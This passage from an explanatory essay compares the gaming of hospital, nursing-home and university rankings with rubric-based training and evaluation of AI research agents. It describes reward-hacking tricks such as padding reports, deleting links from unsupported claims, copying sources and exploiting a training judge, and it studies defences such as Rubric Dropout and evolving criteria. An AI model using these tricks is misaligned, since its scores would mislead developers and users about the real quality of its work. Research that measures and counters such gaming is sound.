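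Of the patients admitted during inspections, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the surrounding weeks. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.12 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 0.01 to 0.22). That is roughly 290 fewer deaths among the 244,787 patients admitted during inspections, with an interval of about 25 to 540. To check whether chance could explain the result, the researchers shuffled the inspection dates 1,000 times, and the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the shuffled ones. The adjusted difference was larger in major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points.

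The number of admissions didn't change significantly, so there is no sign that hospitals turned patients away. *C. difficile* infections and the study's other safety measures didn't change significantly either. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny* that the researchers saw no direct link between the lower death rate and what inspectors focus on, and that they suspected staff were more vigilant. In Harvard Chan School's *Patients’ chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections*, Barnett compares this to drivers slowing down when they see a police car.

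By the working test, this isn't gaming, because fewer patients died. But the death rate was higher again in the weeks after the inspectors left, so anyone who judged a hospital by its inspection week would slightly overrate its usual care.

Research agents could produce the same kind of gap without any leaked answers. A developer that knows a run will count towards a leaderboard could allow the agent more searches than paying customers get. The reports would really be better, but customers wouldn't receive them. The size of such a gap can't be estimated from the hospital study, which shows only that good performance under observation may not last. Barnett and colleagues could measure the difference because Medicare records deaths every week, whether or not inspectors are present. The closest equivalent for research agents would be to score a random sample of the reports customers receive.

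## Designs that verify evidence and penalise faults

A scoring body can publish its whole formula and still make it harder to earn points without quality. It can use records that are hard to falsify, limit how much one indicator can add to the score, check a sample of submissions, or deduct points for faults.

| Design | Gaming it targets | Evidence so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll records for nursing-home staffing | Misreporting, extra staff before inspections | Before and after | Daily records from some 15,000 homes |
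| Automatic downgrade for days without a registered nurse | Hiding bad days in an average | Before and after, no comparison group | Ignores very short shifts |
| New law-school formula | Effort shifting, misreporting | Plausible only | Rewards schools that pay for graduates' jobs |
| Cap on self-citations | Universities citing themselves | Not yet in force | May discount legitimate citations |
| Audits | Misreporting | Mostly plausible | Staff time |
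| Negative weights in rubrics | Padding, listed errors | Weak effect in small experiments | A criterion for every fault |
| Checking cited pages | Unsupported claims | Untested in training | Thousands of page checks |

### Payroll records in nursing homes

Until 2018, CMS rated a nursing home's staffing on the home's own unverified report for the two weeks before an inspection. Homes sometimes guessed when inspectors would come and brought in extra staff. CMS's *Transition to Payroll-Based Journal (PBJ) Data* (2018) announced that the ratings would use daily payroll records from April of that year. CMS averages these records over each quarter.

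If a home employs 20% more staff for two weeks, its reported staffing would have risen by 20% under the old method, but its average over a 91-day quarter rises by only about 3%. To raise that average by 20%, the home has to pay the extra staff for the whole quarter, and residents benefit throughout.

Reported staffing fell when the method changed. KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* compared the two sets of figures for more than 14,000 homes and found that seven in ten had lower staffing in the payroll records, with an average decrease of 12%. A Harvard and Vanderbilt study, described in the trade publication McKnight's, also put the share at 70%. The gap was widest at for-profit homes.

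CMS discouraged the comparison because the methods cover different periods and count nurses' hours differently. Those differences are a fair reason not to read the whole 12% as false reporting. Some of the missing staff had probably been there only briefly. Huang and Hirth found that daily staffing in Oklahoma's nursing homes rose by an average of 6.3% during inspections from 2007 to 2012. A fifth of the homes raised it by an average of 23.6%.

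Many homes kept their stars after the switch because CMS still graded them against each other. If every home had exaggerated by 12%, correcting all of them would have changed no one's position. The homes that gained had exaggerated least. Ratings fell a year later because CMS raised its standards. Kramer (2019), in *Why is CMS emphasizing staffing more in the Five-Star ratings*, calculated that the average rating dropped by 0.3 stars for all nursing staff and 0.5 for registered nurses.

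According to *Invisible staffing churn in nursing homes*, CMS's payroll-based turnover measures miss a growing short-term workforce. A home could therefore meet its staffing-hours target with workers who barely know the residents.

### Days without a registered nurse

Federal rules require nursing homes to have a registered nurse on site for eight hours every day, but a quarterly average can hide days without one. In the last three months of 2017, one in four homes reported at least one day without a registered nurse. In April 2018 CMS announced that a home with seven or more such days in a quarter would get one star for staffing.

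That July, CMS gave the lowest staffing rating to 1,387 of 15,616 homes, some because they had sent no payroll data or data that CMS could not verify. KFF Health News' *1,400 Nursing Homes Get Lower Medicare Ratings Because Of Staffing Concerns* found that about half of these homes also lost overall stars, while 79 still had an overall rating of five stars.

*Some Nursing Homes' Reported Staffing Levels in 2018 Raise Concerns* (2020), by the federal health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), then examined how 12,862 homes responded over the year. It found that the number of homes with seven or more days in a quarter without a registered nurse fell by 27%, while the number reporting days with some registered-nurse time, but less than the required eight hours, rose by 7%.

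The 7% applies to a larger group than the 27%. At some point in 2018, 1,135 homes had enough nurse-free days to trigger the penalty, and 4,444 had days with too few hours. If the quarterly numbers were in similar proportion, each change involved about 300 homes, though not necessarily the same ones.

A nurse who works a four-hour shift is better for residents than no nurse, and the inspector general considered the trends an overall improvement. But a one-hour shift avoids the penalty as well as an eight-hour one. Some homes may also have become better at recording nurses who were already there, since the payroll system can miss unpaid hours worked by salaried staff. Without a comparison group, it isn't possible to tell these explanations apart from the figures.

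CMS (2019) later tightened the rule from seven days to four. This catches more homes but doesn't close the gap in the rule. Deducting points for each missing hour would have given homes a reason to lengthen a one-hour shift.

### Inspections after the switch

Payroll records also show that homes increase staffing when inspectors visit. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) compared each home's staffing around an inspection with its usual staffing on the same day of the week in the same month. On the peak day, nurses worked 10.2 more hours in total than usual and nursing assistants 6.6 more. Staffing returned to normal or slightly below it the day after the inspection ended.

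Homes also reduced their number of residents. Admissions fell by 9% on the peak day, and temporary discharges rose by 4%. Nearly all the extra discharged patients later returned to the same home, mostly after a hospital stay. This selection could harm a patient whom the home moves for no medical reason.

The staffing rating now covers a whole quarter, so a few days of extra nurses barely affect it. The inspection rating still depends on what inspectors find over a few days, so a brief effort can raise it.

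Even so, the inspection ratings contain useful information. Chen and Dillender used how far patients lived from high-rated and low-rated nursing homes to separate the effect of the nursing home from differences between patients. Staying in a high-rated home reduced deaths within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. The ratings explained about a tenth of the variation in how homes affected mortality. If most homes improve by a similar amount for inspections, their order can stay roughly right while every rating is too high. Such ratings may be good enough for a family choosing between two homes, but they're a poor basis for deciding whether a home meets a minimum standard.

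### The law-school boycott

*Have commercial university rankings finally gone too far?* notes that leading American professional schools have campaigned against the U.S. News law and medical rankings. In November 2022 the law schools at Yale and Harvard said they would stop supplying data, and dozens of others followed. Critics objected that the formula discouraged schools from supporting public-interest careers and students who needed financial aid.

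U.S. News rebuilt the ranking around data that the American Bar Association, which accredits law schools, already published. It also changed the weights in the edition of May 2023:

| Indicator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation surveys | 40% | 25% |
| Graduates' employment | 18% | 33% |
| Bar exam results | 3% | 25% |
| Entrants' test scores and grades | 20% | 9% |
| Spending and financial aid | 10% | 0% |

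The new weights reduce the reward for using scholarships to attract students with high test scores and for sending brochures to rival deans. The data are only partly independent of the schools, because state examiners decide who passes the bar exam but schools report their graduates' jobs to the Bar Association.

Schools can respond to the new formula by improving teaching and career advice, which is good, or by dismissing students who seem likely to fail the bar, which is more doubtful. U.S. News also began to give full credit for long-term, full-time jobs that the school itself pays for, which it had previously discounted. In a class of 200, paying for five fellowships could raise the employment rate by 2.5 percentage points. Even paying for fellowships wouldn't always be gaming, because a fellowship at a legal charity may be an excellent first job.

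It is still unclear whether schools have shifted effort toward the new indicators. A general rise in employment wouldn't show that they have, because law graduates' prospects depend heavily on how many lawyers firms are hiring. It would be better evidence if school-funded jobs or dismissals grew faster at schools that stood to gain a place.

### A cap on self-citations

Times Higher Education, a British magazine, ranks universities partly by how often researchers cite their work. In September, it announced in *Metric modifications will help maintain rankings quality* (2026) that the 2028 edition would cap self-citations to protect the ranking from manipulation.

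The problem is older than research agents. In 2010, Times Higher Education ranked the University of Alexandria in Egypt among the top five in the world for research impact. One researcher there had cited his own work heavily and traded citations with a few friends, and the ranking formula gave extra credit for citations in a field that had few. More recently, the University of Technology in Iraq required students to cite its own journals to graduate, according to a Retraction Watch report excerpted by Library Learning Space. The university had the fifth-highest self-citation rate among the 1,500 universities that published the most.

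A year before the announcement, THE's chief global affairs officer had argued against removing all self-citations. In *Protecting the integrity of university rankings*, Baty (2025) wrote that researchers often build on their own earlier work, or on that of colleagues at the same university, and that excluding these citations would penalise some of the most innovative research. A cap is a compromise that keeps ordinary self-citation and limits the excess.

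Suppose the cap allowed self-citations to make up at most a share $c$ of the citations that count. With $E$ citations from outside and $S$ from within, the university's total would be

$$E + \min\!\left(S,\ \frac{c}{1-c}\,E\right).$$

If self-citations were capped at 20% of the citations counted, a university with 80 outside citations and 120 of its own would be credited with 100 instead of 200, and more self-citations would add nothing.

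But every new outside citation would now add 1.25 to the total, because it also lets a quarter of a self-citation count. If two such universities each redirected 60 of their self-citations to the other, each would have 140 outside citations, and 35 of its 60 remaining self-citations would count. Each total would rise from 100 to 175. Such a cap therefore makes a citation ring, in which researchers agree to cite each other, more rewarding.

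Citation rings are harder to detect than self-citation, because each citation comes from a different institution. *Uncovering a "citation ring"* (Fisch, 2026) describes allegations about a computer scientist in China with more than 1,000 co-authors and 23,000 citations. An economist who examined the published editorial records alleged that the scientist and his co-authors passed peer-review work to each other and insisted that authors cite the group's papers. The scientist denies any coordination or pressure.

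Journal Citation Reports, an index that rates journals by their citations, enforced a similar rule when it suspended 329 of them for excessive self-citation between 2007 and 2017. Minding the Campus' *How Junk Citations Have Discredited the Academy* (2023) says journals found ways around the limits on self-citation.

A cap that is too low could also penalise honest researchers. In the biological sciences, authors typically cite their own work in 8% to 13% of their references, and rates above 20% are uncommon, according to Times Higher Education's *Avoid imposing ‘rigid rules’ on self-citations, journals told*. A university's rate also includes citations between colleagues, so it could be higher, especially in a field that only a few institutions study.

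As another defence, THE already gives more credit for citations from papers that are themselves influential. This makes a ring of obscure papers that cite each other less useful, though a ring whose members have become highly cited would still benefit. Baty also says that THE and its data supplier look for universities with unusually high rates of self-citation or retraction and can investigate them. Leiden Madtrics' *When Impact Signals Become Noisy* describes a separate index of such warning signs, which its developers treat as a reason to look more closely, not as proof of misconduct.

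None of these measures would address every way to gain from citations. *Gaming the Metrics* examined 18 universities whose research output had grown extraordinarily fast while their staff became much less likely to be first or corresponding author. Those staff may have been adding their names to work led elsewhere. Anyone could cite such papers, so a cap on self-citation would hardly affect the citations they receive.

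### What auditors can check

Nursing homes still submit their own payroll data, so the new system depends partly on audits. CMS gives a home one star for staffing if an audit finds large differences between reported and verified hours, or if the home misses the deadline.

Whether this deters false reports depends on how often CMS audits. Suppose a home gains $G$ from a false report and loses $L$ if an audit catches it, with probability $p$. Cheating doesn't pay if

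$$p\,L > (1-p)\,G.$$

If an audit would catch one false report in twenty, the loss from being caught must be more than 19 times the gain from cheating to deter false reporting. A nursing home that exaggerates its staffing to get four stars instead of three can lose only two stars relative to its honest rating. If stars were the only incentive, CMS would have to catch more than a third of false reports to deter them. Fines and the risk of prosecution make the real penalty larger.

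Audits work best when an independent record exists. New York's auditors can check a heart patient's reported lung disease against the medical file, but may find it hard to reject a doctor's generous reading of a borderline case. A Columbia professor found the university's errors by comparing its figures with public records. Publishing class directories and staff lists lets outsiders do some of the auditing at little cost to the ranking body.

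Narrative statements are harder to check. The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) periodically assesses universities' research and influences their public funding. Universities' submissions include written accounts of their research culture. Times Higher Education's *Fears over ‘polishing’ of REF statements spark audit calls* (June 2026) reported that verifying these accounts had become a key concern for the panellists finalising the guidance. Experts feared that the format encouraged universities to exaggerate in ways that would be hard to prove.

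An auditor can use records to check a claim that 60% of junior researchers had a mentor last year, but not a claim that the university has "a vibrant and supportive culture". Requiring a figure or document for each important claim would help, but it would also push universities toward activities that are easy to count, which is one of the problems a narrative is supposed to avoid.

### Negative weights and rules against gaming

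In ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues penalise more serious faults more heavily. A minor tangent has a weight of −1, faulty logic or poor advice −2 or −3, and an error that makes the report harmful or invalidates its reasoning −4 or −5. They wrote these criteria to catch likely mistakes, including false statements, irrelevance and verbosity. But they scored finished products, so their results don't show whether penalties would change what an agent learns to write.

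Padding can still raise a report's score under this system. If a new paragraph meets a +3 criterion and triggers a −1 penalty for a tangent, the report gains 2 points. Further tangents don't lower the score, because the rubric deducts the point only once. The nursing-home rule had a similar flaw, since a home that already had seven days without a nurse faced no further penalty for an eighth.

Training experiments by Ryu and colleagues support this concern. Heavier penalties barely helped, while scoring each sentence separately did much better. Deductions that grow with the number of faults therefore look more promising than one large penalty, although the evidence comes from short medical answers.

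When inspectors cited nursing homes for specific faults, the results were also mixed. Chen and Dillender followed homes after 14 kinds of citation and found that some led to lasting improvements in the cited area, but that effects were limited where the standard seemed less precise and the fines were lower.

Explicit anti-gaming criteria that are specific enough to apply consistently may be easy to evade. For example, a rubric could deduct 3 points if a report repeats the same caveat under several headings. A judge can apply that rule fairly consistently, but an agent could avoid the penalty by writing a different empty caveat each time. A rule against "padding" covers both tricks, but it leaves the judge to decide what counts as padding.

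Adding examples to a criterion makes it clearer. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, short examples raised agreement between judge models and people on yes-or-no verdicts by 0.01 to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while having a language model expand the criteria lowered it by about 0.2. But if the rubric is public, the agent can also copy the examples of good content and learn from the examples of faults which versions to avoid.

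### Checking claims against cited pages

DeepResearch Bench's citation check, FACT, ranks agents differently depending on whether the evaluator uses the number of supported citations or the percentage of citations that are supported. Perplexity's agent averaged 31 supported citations per report, far fewer than Google's, but a larger share of its citations were supported. Rewarding the count encourages unnecessary citations, and rewarding the percentage encourages agents to cite only the safest claims.

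An agent can also raise its score by selecting which claims the check covers. Suppose a report has 30 cited claims and the cited pages support 27 of them, for a score of 90%. Deleting the links from the other three raises the score to 100%, although the report still makes those claims.

DEER makes that harder, because the program that Han and colleagues built also checks a sentence against the sources of earlier sentences it depends on:

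$$V(s) = C(s) \cup \bigcup_{k \in R(s)} C(k)$$

Here $C(s)$ is the set of sources that sentence $s$ cites, $R(s)$ is the set of earlier sentences it depends on, and $V(s)$ is the set of sources the program will check. If an agent deletes a link from a sentence that builds on a cited one, the program can still test the claim. If the agent links the sentence to the wrong source, the claim will usually fail the check, because that source has to support it.

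The method therefore favours false alarms over false passes. A developer could reduce the false alarms by attaching a link to every sentence, but this would make reports more tiresome to read. The check still misses a free-standing claim with no source anywhere in the report.

Checking every citation also takes a lot of work. At about 137 citations per report, Google's rate in 2025, the 100 tasks in DeepResearch Bench would require nearly 14,000 checks. Mahmoud and colleagues had their model attempt each question 16 times in training, which at the same rate would require about 2,200 checks per question.

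Checking a random sample of citations takes less work than checking them all. If a tenth of a report's citations are unsupported, a random sample of ten will include none of them about 35% of the time. That is too unreliable for judging a single report, but over thousands of training attempts the average penalty would still be about right. Nobody has yet published a comparison of research agents trained with and without such a check, so the remedy is plausible but not yet demonstrated.

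### When a supported claim is false

Even a perfect citation check passes a false claim if the claim matches what an unreliable source says. For example, a report could cite a supplement maker's website for the claim that its pills halve the number of colds people catch.

Training could make this worse, because an agent that earns points for support has a reason to keep searching until it finds some. Suppose a claim is false and each relevant page has a 4% chance of asserting it anyway. If the pages are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 supports the claim is

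$$1 - 0.96^{50} \approx 87\%.$$

Research agents often make hundreds of searches, so finding a page that supports a claim is weak evidence unless the agent also counts the pages that disagree. A careful researcher who found one supporting page and 49 that contradicted the claim or failed to confirm it would reject the claim, but the citation check covers only the supporting page.

A supported claim can also mislead in more ordinary ways. The cited page may have been right in 2023 but be out of date now, or it may accurately describe one small trial when three larger ones found the opposite. Companies can also publish pages hoping that research agents will cite them.

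Evaluators could give more credit for reliable sources, as THE does for citations from influential papers, or have a second agent search for contrary evidence. Both would catch some false claims that FACT misses. But the judge would have to decide which sources are reliable, and on a disputed question it may have less relevant information than the agent it is scoring.

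## Designs that hide, change or vary the criteria

A scoring body can also make its criteria harder to optimize against by keeping them secret, revising them every year or scoring a different selection of them each time. Similarly, students who have the syllabus but not the exam questions are safest studying all of it.

### Hiding the weights

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces the idea of hiding or varying the criteria to Jeremy Bentham, who recommended it for civil-service exams in 1830. In 2004 two British researchers, Bevan and Hood, proposed making the scoring of England's hospitals less predictable. U.S. News said in 2010 that it would move away from being "totally transparent about key methodology details".

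Ederer and colleagues extended Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to work out when secrecy helps. An agent has two tasks and finds one of them easier, but only the agent knows which. Each unit of effort on the harder task burdens the agent $\lambda$ times as much. The employer wants both tasks done, but if she publishes equal weights, the agent does only the easier one. A higher reward for one task appeals most to agents who already find that task easy. No menu of published weighted sums can get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks.

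Suppose instead that a coin flip decides which task counts more, and the agent has to choose how to work without knowing the result. The pay is either

$$\alpha + \beta x_1 + k\beta x_2 \quad\text{or}\quad \alpha + \beta x_2 + k\beta x_1,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the measured results, $\alpha$ is a fixed sum, $\beta$ is the reward per unit on the favoured task and $k$, which is less than 1, sets how much the other task counts. An agent who dislikes risk will do some of both tasks as insurance against an unlucky flip. If the agent does both, the difference in effort between the easier and the harder task is

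$$e_{\text{easy}} - e_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{r\beta(1-k)}\,\ln\frac{\lambda-k}{1-k\lambda},$$

where $r$ measures how much the agent dislikes risk. Suppose the harder task costs 20% more effort, only the favoured task pays anything ($k=0$) and $\beta=1$. The agent then divides its effort like this:

| Dislike of risk ($r$) | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 71% | 29% |
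| 0.5 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.4 or less | 100% | 0% |

Total effort weighted by its cost is the same in the first three rows, so uncertainty doesn't make the agent work less. But it does make the job less attractive, so the employer has to pay extra or the agent may turn it down.

Published weights work better if the employer knows which task is harder, because she can reward that task more. They also work better if the agent barely minds risk or if the employer gains little from having both tasks done. Hidden weights do best when the agent only slightly prefers one task, or when the agent strongly dislikes risk and the measurements contain little noise.

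The comparison covers only weighted sums. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated published formula could encourage the same balance at lower cost, though agents might struggle to understand it. Some published formulas that encourage balance are simple, such as DRBench Pro's geometric mean of breadth and depth.

Unlike the agent in the model, who can turn the job down, colleges can't really opt out of being ranked. Reed College in Oregon stopped sending data to U.S. News in the 1990s, and the magazine ranked it anyway, with lower scores in some categories. BestColleges' *Do College Rankings Matter?* (2022) cites an independent analysis that found Reed should have been 38th among liberal arts colleges in 2019, when it was ranked 90th. A ranking body can therefore make its formula less predictable and leave the colleges to bear the risk.

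Another difference is that reinforcement learning generally pushes a model toward a higher average reward, which makes it more like the agent in the bottom row of the table. If the weights vary at random around a fixed average, the best strategy is usually the same as with the average weights. A company that fears an embarrassing leaderboard result may be much more risk-averse than its training program, so hidden weights are more likely to influence engineers' decisions than to affect the training itself.

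### What secrecy costs

Colin Diver was dean of the University of Pennsylvania's law school when U.S. News began ranking law schools every year. In *The Rankings Farce*, Diver (2022) recalls that over nine years the school moved between seventh and 12th place "for reasons that remained a complete mystery to me". Whenever it fell, alumni asked what had gone wrong. A score that a dean can't explain is little help in deciding what to improve, and hiding the formula would make the score even harder to explain.

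Hiding the criteria also makes a score harder to contest. Thaddeus could show that Columbia's class sizes were wrong because U.S. News had published what counted as a class. A developer that believes a judge wrongly failed its report on a hidden criterion can't tell which criterion to dispute.

Hiding the rubric also makes it hard for buyers to tell what a score measures. A hospital choosing a research agent to summarise drug trials would want to know whether the score penalises false claims, but it couldn't see whether a hidden rubric gave most of its weight to formatting. An evaluator that also sold services to developers could favour a client, and outsiders would have trouble proving it.

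Some of those being scored may be able to work out hidden criteria. Washington Monthly (2022) reports that colleges often have research staff who work out how to climb the rankings. If the weights were secret, the colleges with the largest staffs would be best placed to infer them from past results. A developer that could submit unlimited reports for scoring could do the same with less effort, for example by adding a sentence about subsidies and checking whether the score rose.

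An evaluator can reduce these drawbacks by publishing the list of qualities it scores and hiding only the weights, or by releasing each rubric after retiring its task. The first option is closer to what Ederer and colleagues studied, since their agent knows both tasks and is unsure only about the reward. If the agent didn't know that one of the tasks counted, uncertainty about the weights would give it no reason to do that task.

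### Changing the formula every year

U.S. News has changed its college ranking formula many times. According to the Rockefeller Institute's *College Rankings*, the magazine steadily reduced the weight of reputation and dropped acceptance rates, which removed the direct reward for attracting applications only to reject them. By the September 2024 edition, it had also dropped class size, so colleges no longer gained directly from capping a class at 19. In 2023 U.S. News said it would stop using data provided by colleges, a claim Kelchen described as mostly true.

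Diver compares all this to Whac-a-Mole. BestColleges quotes him as saying, "Find a loophole, close it. Find another loophole, close that one." When law schools could no longer keep low scorers out of the median by enrolling them part-time, they could still admit them a year later as transfers. In a more recent example, U.S. News didn't count jobs that business graduates held at their own university, and Rutgers University was accused in 2022 of using an employment agency to place MBA graduates in jobs at Rutgers.

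Diver is right that the game has no obvious end, but closing a loophole can still help if the next one is harder to exploit or does less harm. A law school can easily move a student to a part-time programme, but replacing that student with a transfer a year later takes more work. If each new trick is harder than the last, some schools will eventually find it easier to improve.

Frequent changes to the formula also discourage slow investments, a drawback that Whac-a-Mole leaves out. A residence hall may take three years to build, while a college can cap class sizes in one term. If the formula might change next year, the residence hall is the riskier way to gain points. Revisions that target particular tricks avoid most of this problem, because a college can still expect graduation rates to count in three years. Changing all the weights every year would discourage slow investments much more.

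When a ranking changes its formula, readers also can't compare one year's ranks with another's. Leaders of research universities complained in Inside Higher Ed that changes in rank were largely due to changes in method. Diver suspects that U.S. News likes these changes because a reshuffled list brings readers back. The magazine could partly answer both complaints by publishing each college's rank under the old formula beside its rank under the new one. A college that rose 20 places only under the new formula would then find it harder to advertise the rise as improvement.

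### Criteria written during training

A rubric used in training can change much faster than a college ranking. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained a small research agent on rubrics that another model kept revising. They started from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, taught it to search by having it imitate about 16,000 examples, mostly from GPT-5, and then used reinforcement learning. For most questions, the procedure was:

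1. Before training, a program searches the web for the question, and GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the results. These criteria stay in use throughout.
2. At each training step, the agent researches the question several times and writes several reports.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the material the agent found and the existing criteria. It writes new positive criteria for strengths and useful facts that the rubric doesn't yet cover, and new negative criteria for bad habits.
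4. GPT-4.1-mini scores every report, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely.
5. The program discards any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same. It ranks the rest by how widely the scores vary and keeps a fixed number from the top.

Suppose the agent writes four reports. A criterion that all four meet has a standard deviation of 0, so the program drops it. If two reports meet a criterion, the standard deviation is 0.5, and if only one does, it is about 0.43. If the program could keep only one criterion, it would keep the one that splits the reports evenly.

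The negative criteria can penalize tricks that nobody predicted. Shao and colleagues give the example of an agent that copies passages word for word from its sources to score better on citations. GPT-4.1 can detect the copying and add a penalty. Each new trick can therefore be penalized within a training step instead of a year later.

A criterion that separates reports well isn't necessarily a good one. If half the reports include a pointless table and GPT-4.1 favors tables, a criterion that rewards them will rank near the top. The program would also drop a penalty for copying if every report copied, since they would all score the same. Dropping it makes no difference at that step, because a penalty that applies equally to every report doesn't change which one the agent learns to imitate. But the agent can learn to avoid a fault only once at least one report doesn't have it.

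To compare sources of criteria, Shao and colleagues also trained an early version of the agent for 500 steps on rubrics that didn't change:

| Rubric | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric for every question | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| One per question, written without searching | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
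| One per question, written after searching | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

The general rubric raised the score on ScholarQA, which tests summaries of scientific literature, from 73.4 to 80.6, but it lowered scores on the other three benchmarks, so the average hardly changed. Testing only on ScholarQA would have made the rubric look clearly successful. All the training questions in this comparison were scientific, which may explain part of the pattern. Even the rubrics written after a search lowered the ResearchQA score.

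Evolving criteria improved scores modestly. In a longer experiment, removing them and keeping the initial search-based rubric lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on. Shao and colleagues also found that higher training rewards didn't always lead to better benchmark scores.

All four benchmarks use rubrics or model-written criteria, so they might share weaknesses with the training reward. Questions with short, checkable answers are a more independent test. On three sets of these, the agent's average accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% after reinforcement learning, even though that training used only long reports. This suggests the agent got better at finding facts as well as at getting high scores from judges. The gain doesn't show how much the evolving criteria contributed, because no agent trained on a fixed rubric was tested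 on the same questions.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout*, published in August 2026, tries something simpler. It keeps the rubric as written but ignores a random part of it at each training step. The reward is

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}.$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $s_k$ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not, and $m_k$ is 1 if the program keeps the criterion and 0 if it drops it. The program always keeps at least three criteria. It uses the same selection for all 16 attempts at a question, since comparing answers scored on different criteria would be unfair.

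Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria, one of which is good organisation, and a model learns to meet that criterion by opening every answer with a bulleted summary. With the full rubric, the model always gets a sixth of the points from this trick. If the program randomly drops half the criteria, the model gets a third of the points from it half the time and nothing the other half. The average reward for the trick is still a sixth of the points, but it is less reliable.

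The researchers also show mathematically that, before the training algorithm rescales the rewards, dropout leaves the average advantage of each answer unchanged apart from a constant factor. Dropout adds noise, which is greatest for an answer whose lead depends on one heavily weighted criterion. The researchers suggest that this slows the learning of narrow tricks more than the learning of broad improvements, but they call this explanation an intuition, not an established mechanism. Ederer and colleagues' model has a different explanation, in which the agent spreads its effort because it dislikes risk.

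To measure gaming, the researchers had two judges score the same answers every 20 steps. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not used in training. The questions came from separate medical and science benchmarks with their own rubrics. If one judge is simply harsher, the two scores will differ by a steady amount. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the stronger judge's score falls, the model has probably learned to exploit the training judge.

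That happened without dropout. On the medical questions, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Dropout reduced the later decline:

| Stronger judge's score | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| | about 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
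| | about 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science | none | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| | about 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| | about 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

The science result is more impressive, with a gain of 7 points late in training. But even with half the criteria dropped, the model ended 16.4 points below its best score. Stopping training at the right moment would have helped more than dropout did, since the model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5%, about 10 points above the best late average with dropout. A developer would need a stronger judge, or some other warning sign, to know when to stop.

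The medical gains from dropping criteria could be due to chance. The researchers ran nearly every setting once, but they trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2% late in training and the other 23.1%, compared with 23.2% when no criteria were dropped. The second run did not reproduce the first run's 3-point gain.

Dropping too many criteria also lowered the score. At a dropout rate of about 60%, the late medical score was half a point lower than with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered what mattered. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers was worse still, at 1.2 points lower. This is a mild reason for concern about the method of Shao and colleagues, who use a similar principle to decide which criteria to keep. However, they also write new criteria, and the two experiments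 used different tasks.

Rubric criteria often overlap, which weakens dropout. If three criteria all reward a step-by-step layout and the program drops each with a probability of one half, all three disappear together only one time in eight. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole, so the three would disappear half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across both subjects and three model sizes. The largest gain came from the repeated medical setting, where the earlier pair of runs had favoured ordinary dropout by 1.1 points. The science gains were more consistent, at 1.5 to 2.2 points.

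Neither version adds a criterion, so if the full rubric doesn't cover whether the recommended heat pump is big enough for the house, a random selection from it won't either.

### Private test sets

A private test set hides its tasks and criteria from developers. *AA-Briefcase* is a prominent example from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. According to *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026), it has 91 tasks in four private scenarios, each a business project lasting several weeks. The agent works from supplied emails, chat messages and company files instead of searching the web, and produces documents such as financial models and board presentations. A fifth scenario is public, along with its files and grading, but doesn't count toward the score.

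The public scenario answers some of the objections to secrecy. Buyers can see what kind of work the test covers and what the criteria look like, and developers can learn the format, though they can also tune their agents to it. If the private rubrics resemble the public one, an agent that learns to favour what the public rubric rewards will probably score higher on the private tasks too. Keeping those tasks private prevents developers from fitting an agent to particular answers, but it doesn't prevent the agent from shifting effort toward what the rubrics reward.

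Private tests have become common. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in the company's overall index. Five are private and together carry 60% of the weight, including 15% for AA-Briefcase. *The AI Productivity Index* (2025), which uses rubrics to score work in banking, consulting, law and medicine, also has a hidden set of cases.

Little is public about leaks from AA-Briefcase or about developers' access to it. The launch article gives contamination as the reason for keeping the scenarios private, but doesn't explain how Artificial Analysis checks for leaks or whether developers can test unreleased models. Evaluators generally test a closed model by sending the tasks to its developer's servers, so the developer might have the instructions and files even if it never sees the rubric. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but outsiders can't easily verify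 that it complies.

The best-documented case of unequal access is Meta's private testing on Chatbot Arena, and a private test set could give some developers the same advantage. Evaluators could check for leaks by regularly writing new tasks and comparing each model's scores on the old and new ones. If a model did much worse than its rivals only on the new tasks, they would have reason to suspect a leak.

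Hiding a rubric doesn't improve it, so some private tests add other checks. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* page describes a legal benchmark with 120 private tasks, developed with the company Harvey. A document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a significant fabrication.

### Comparing two reports

A judge can also read two reports on the same question and pick the better one. This may avoid some of the rubric's mistakes, because the judge can consider faults that no criterion mentions. When judges compared the trained and untrained versions of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model without using the rubric, they usually preferred the untrained version's answers.

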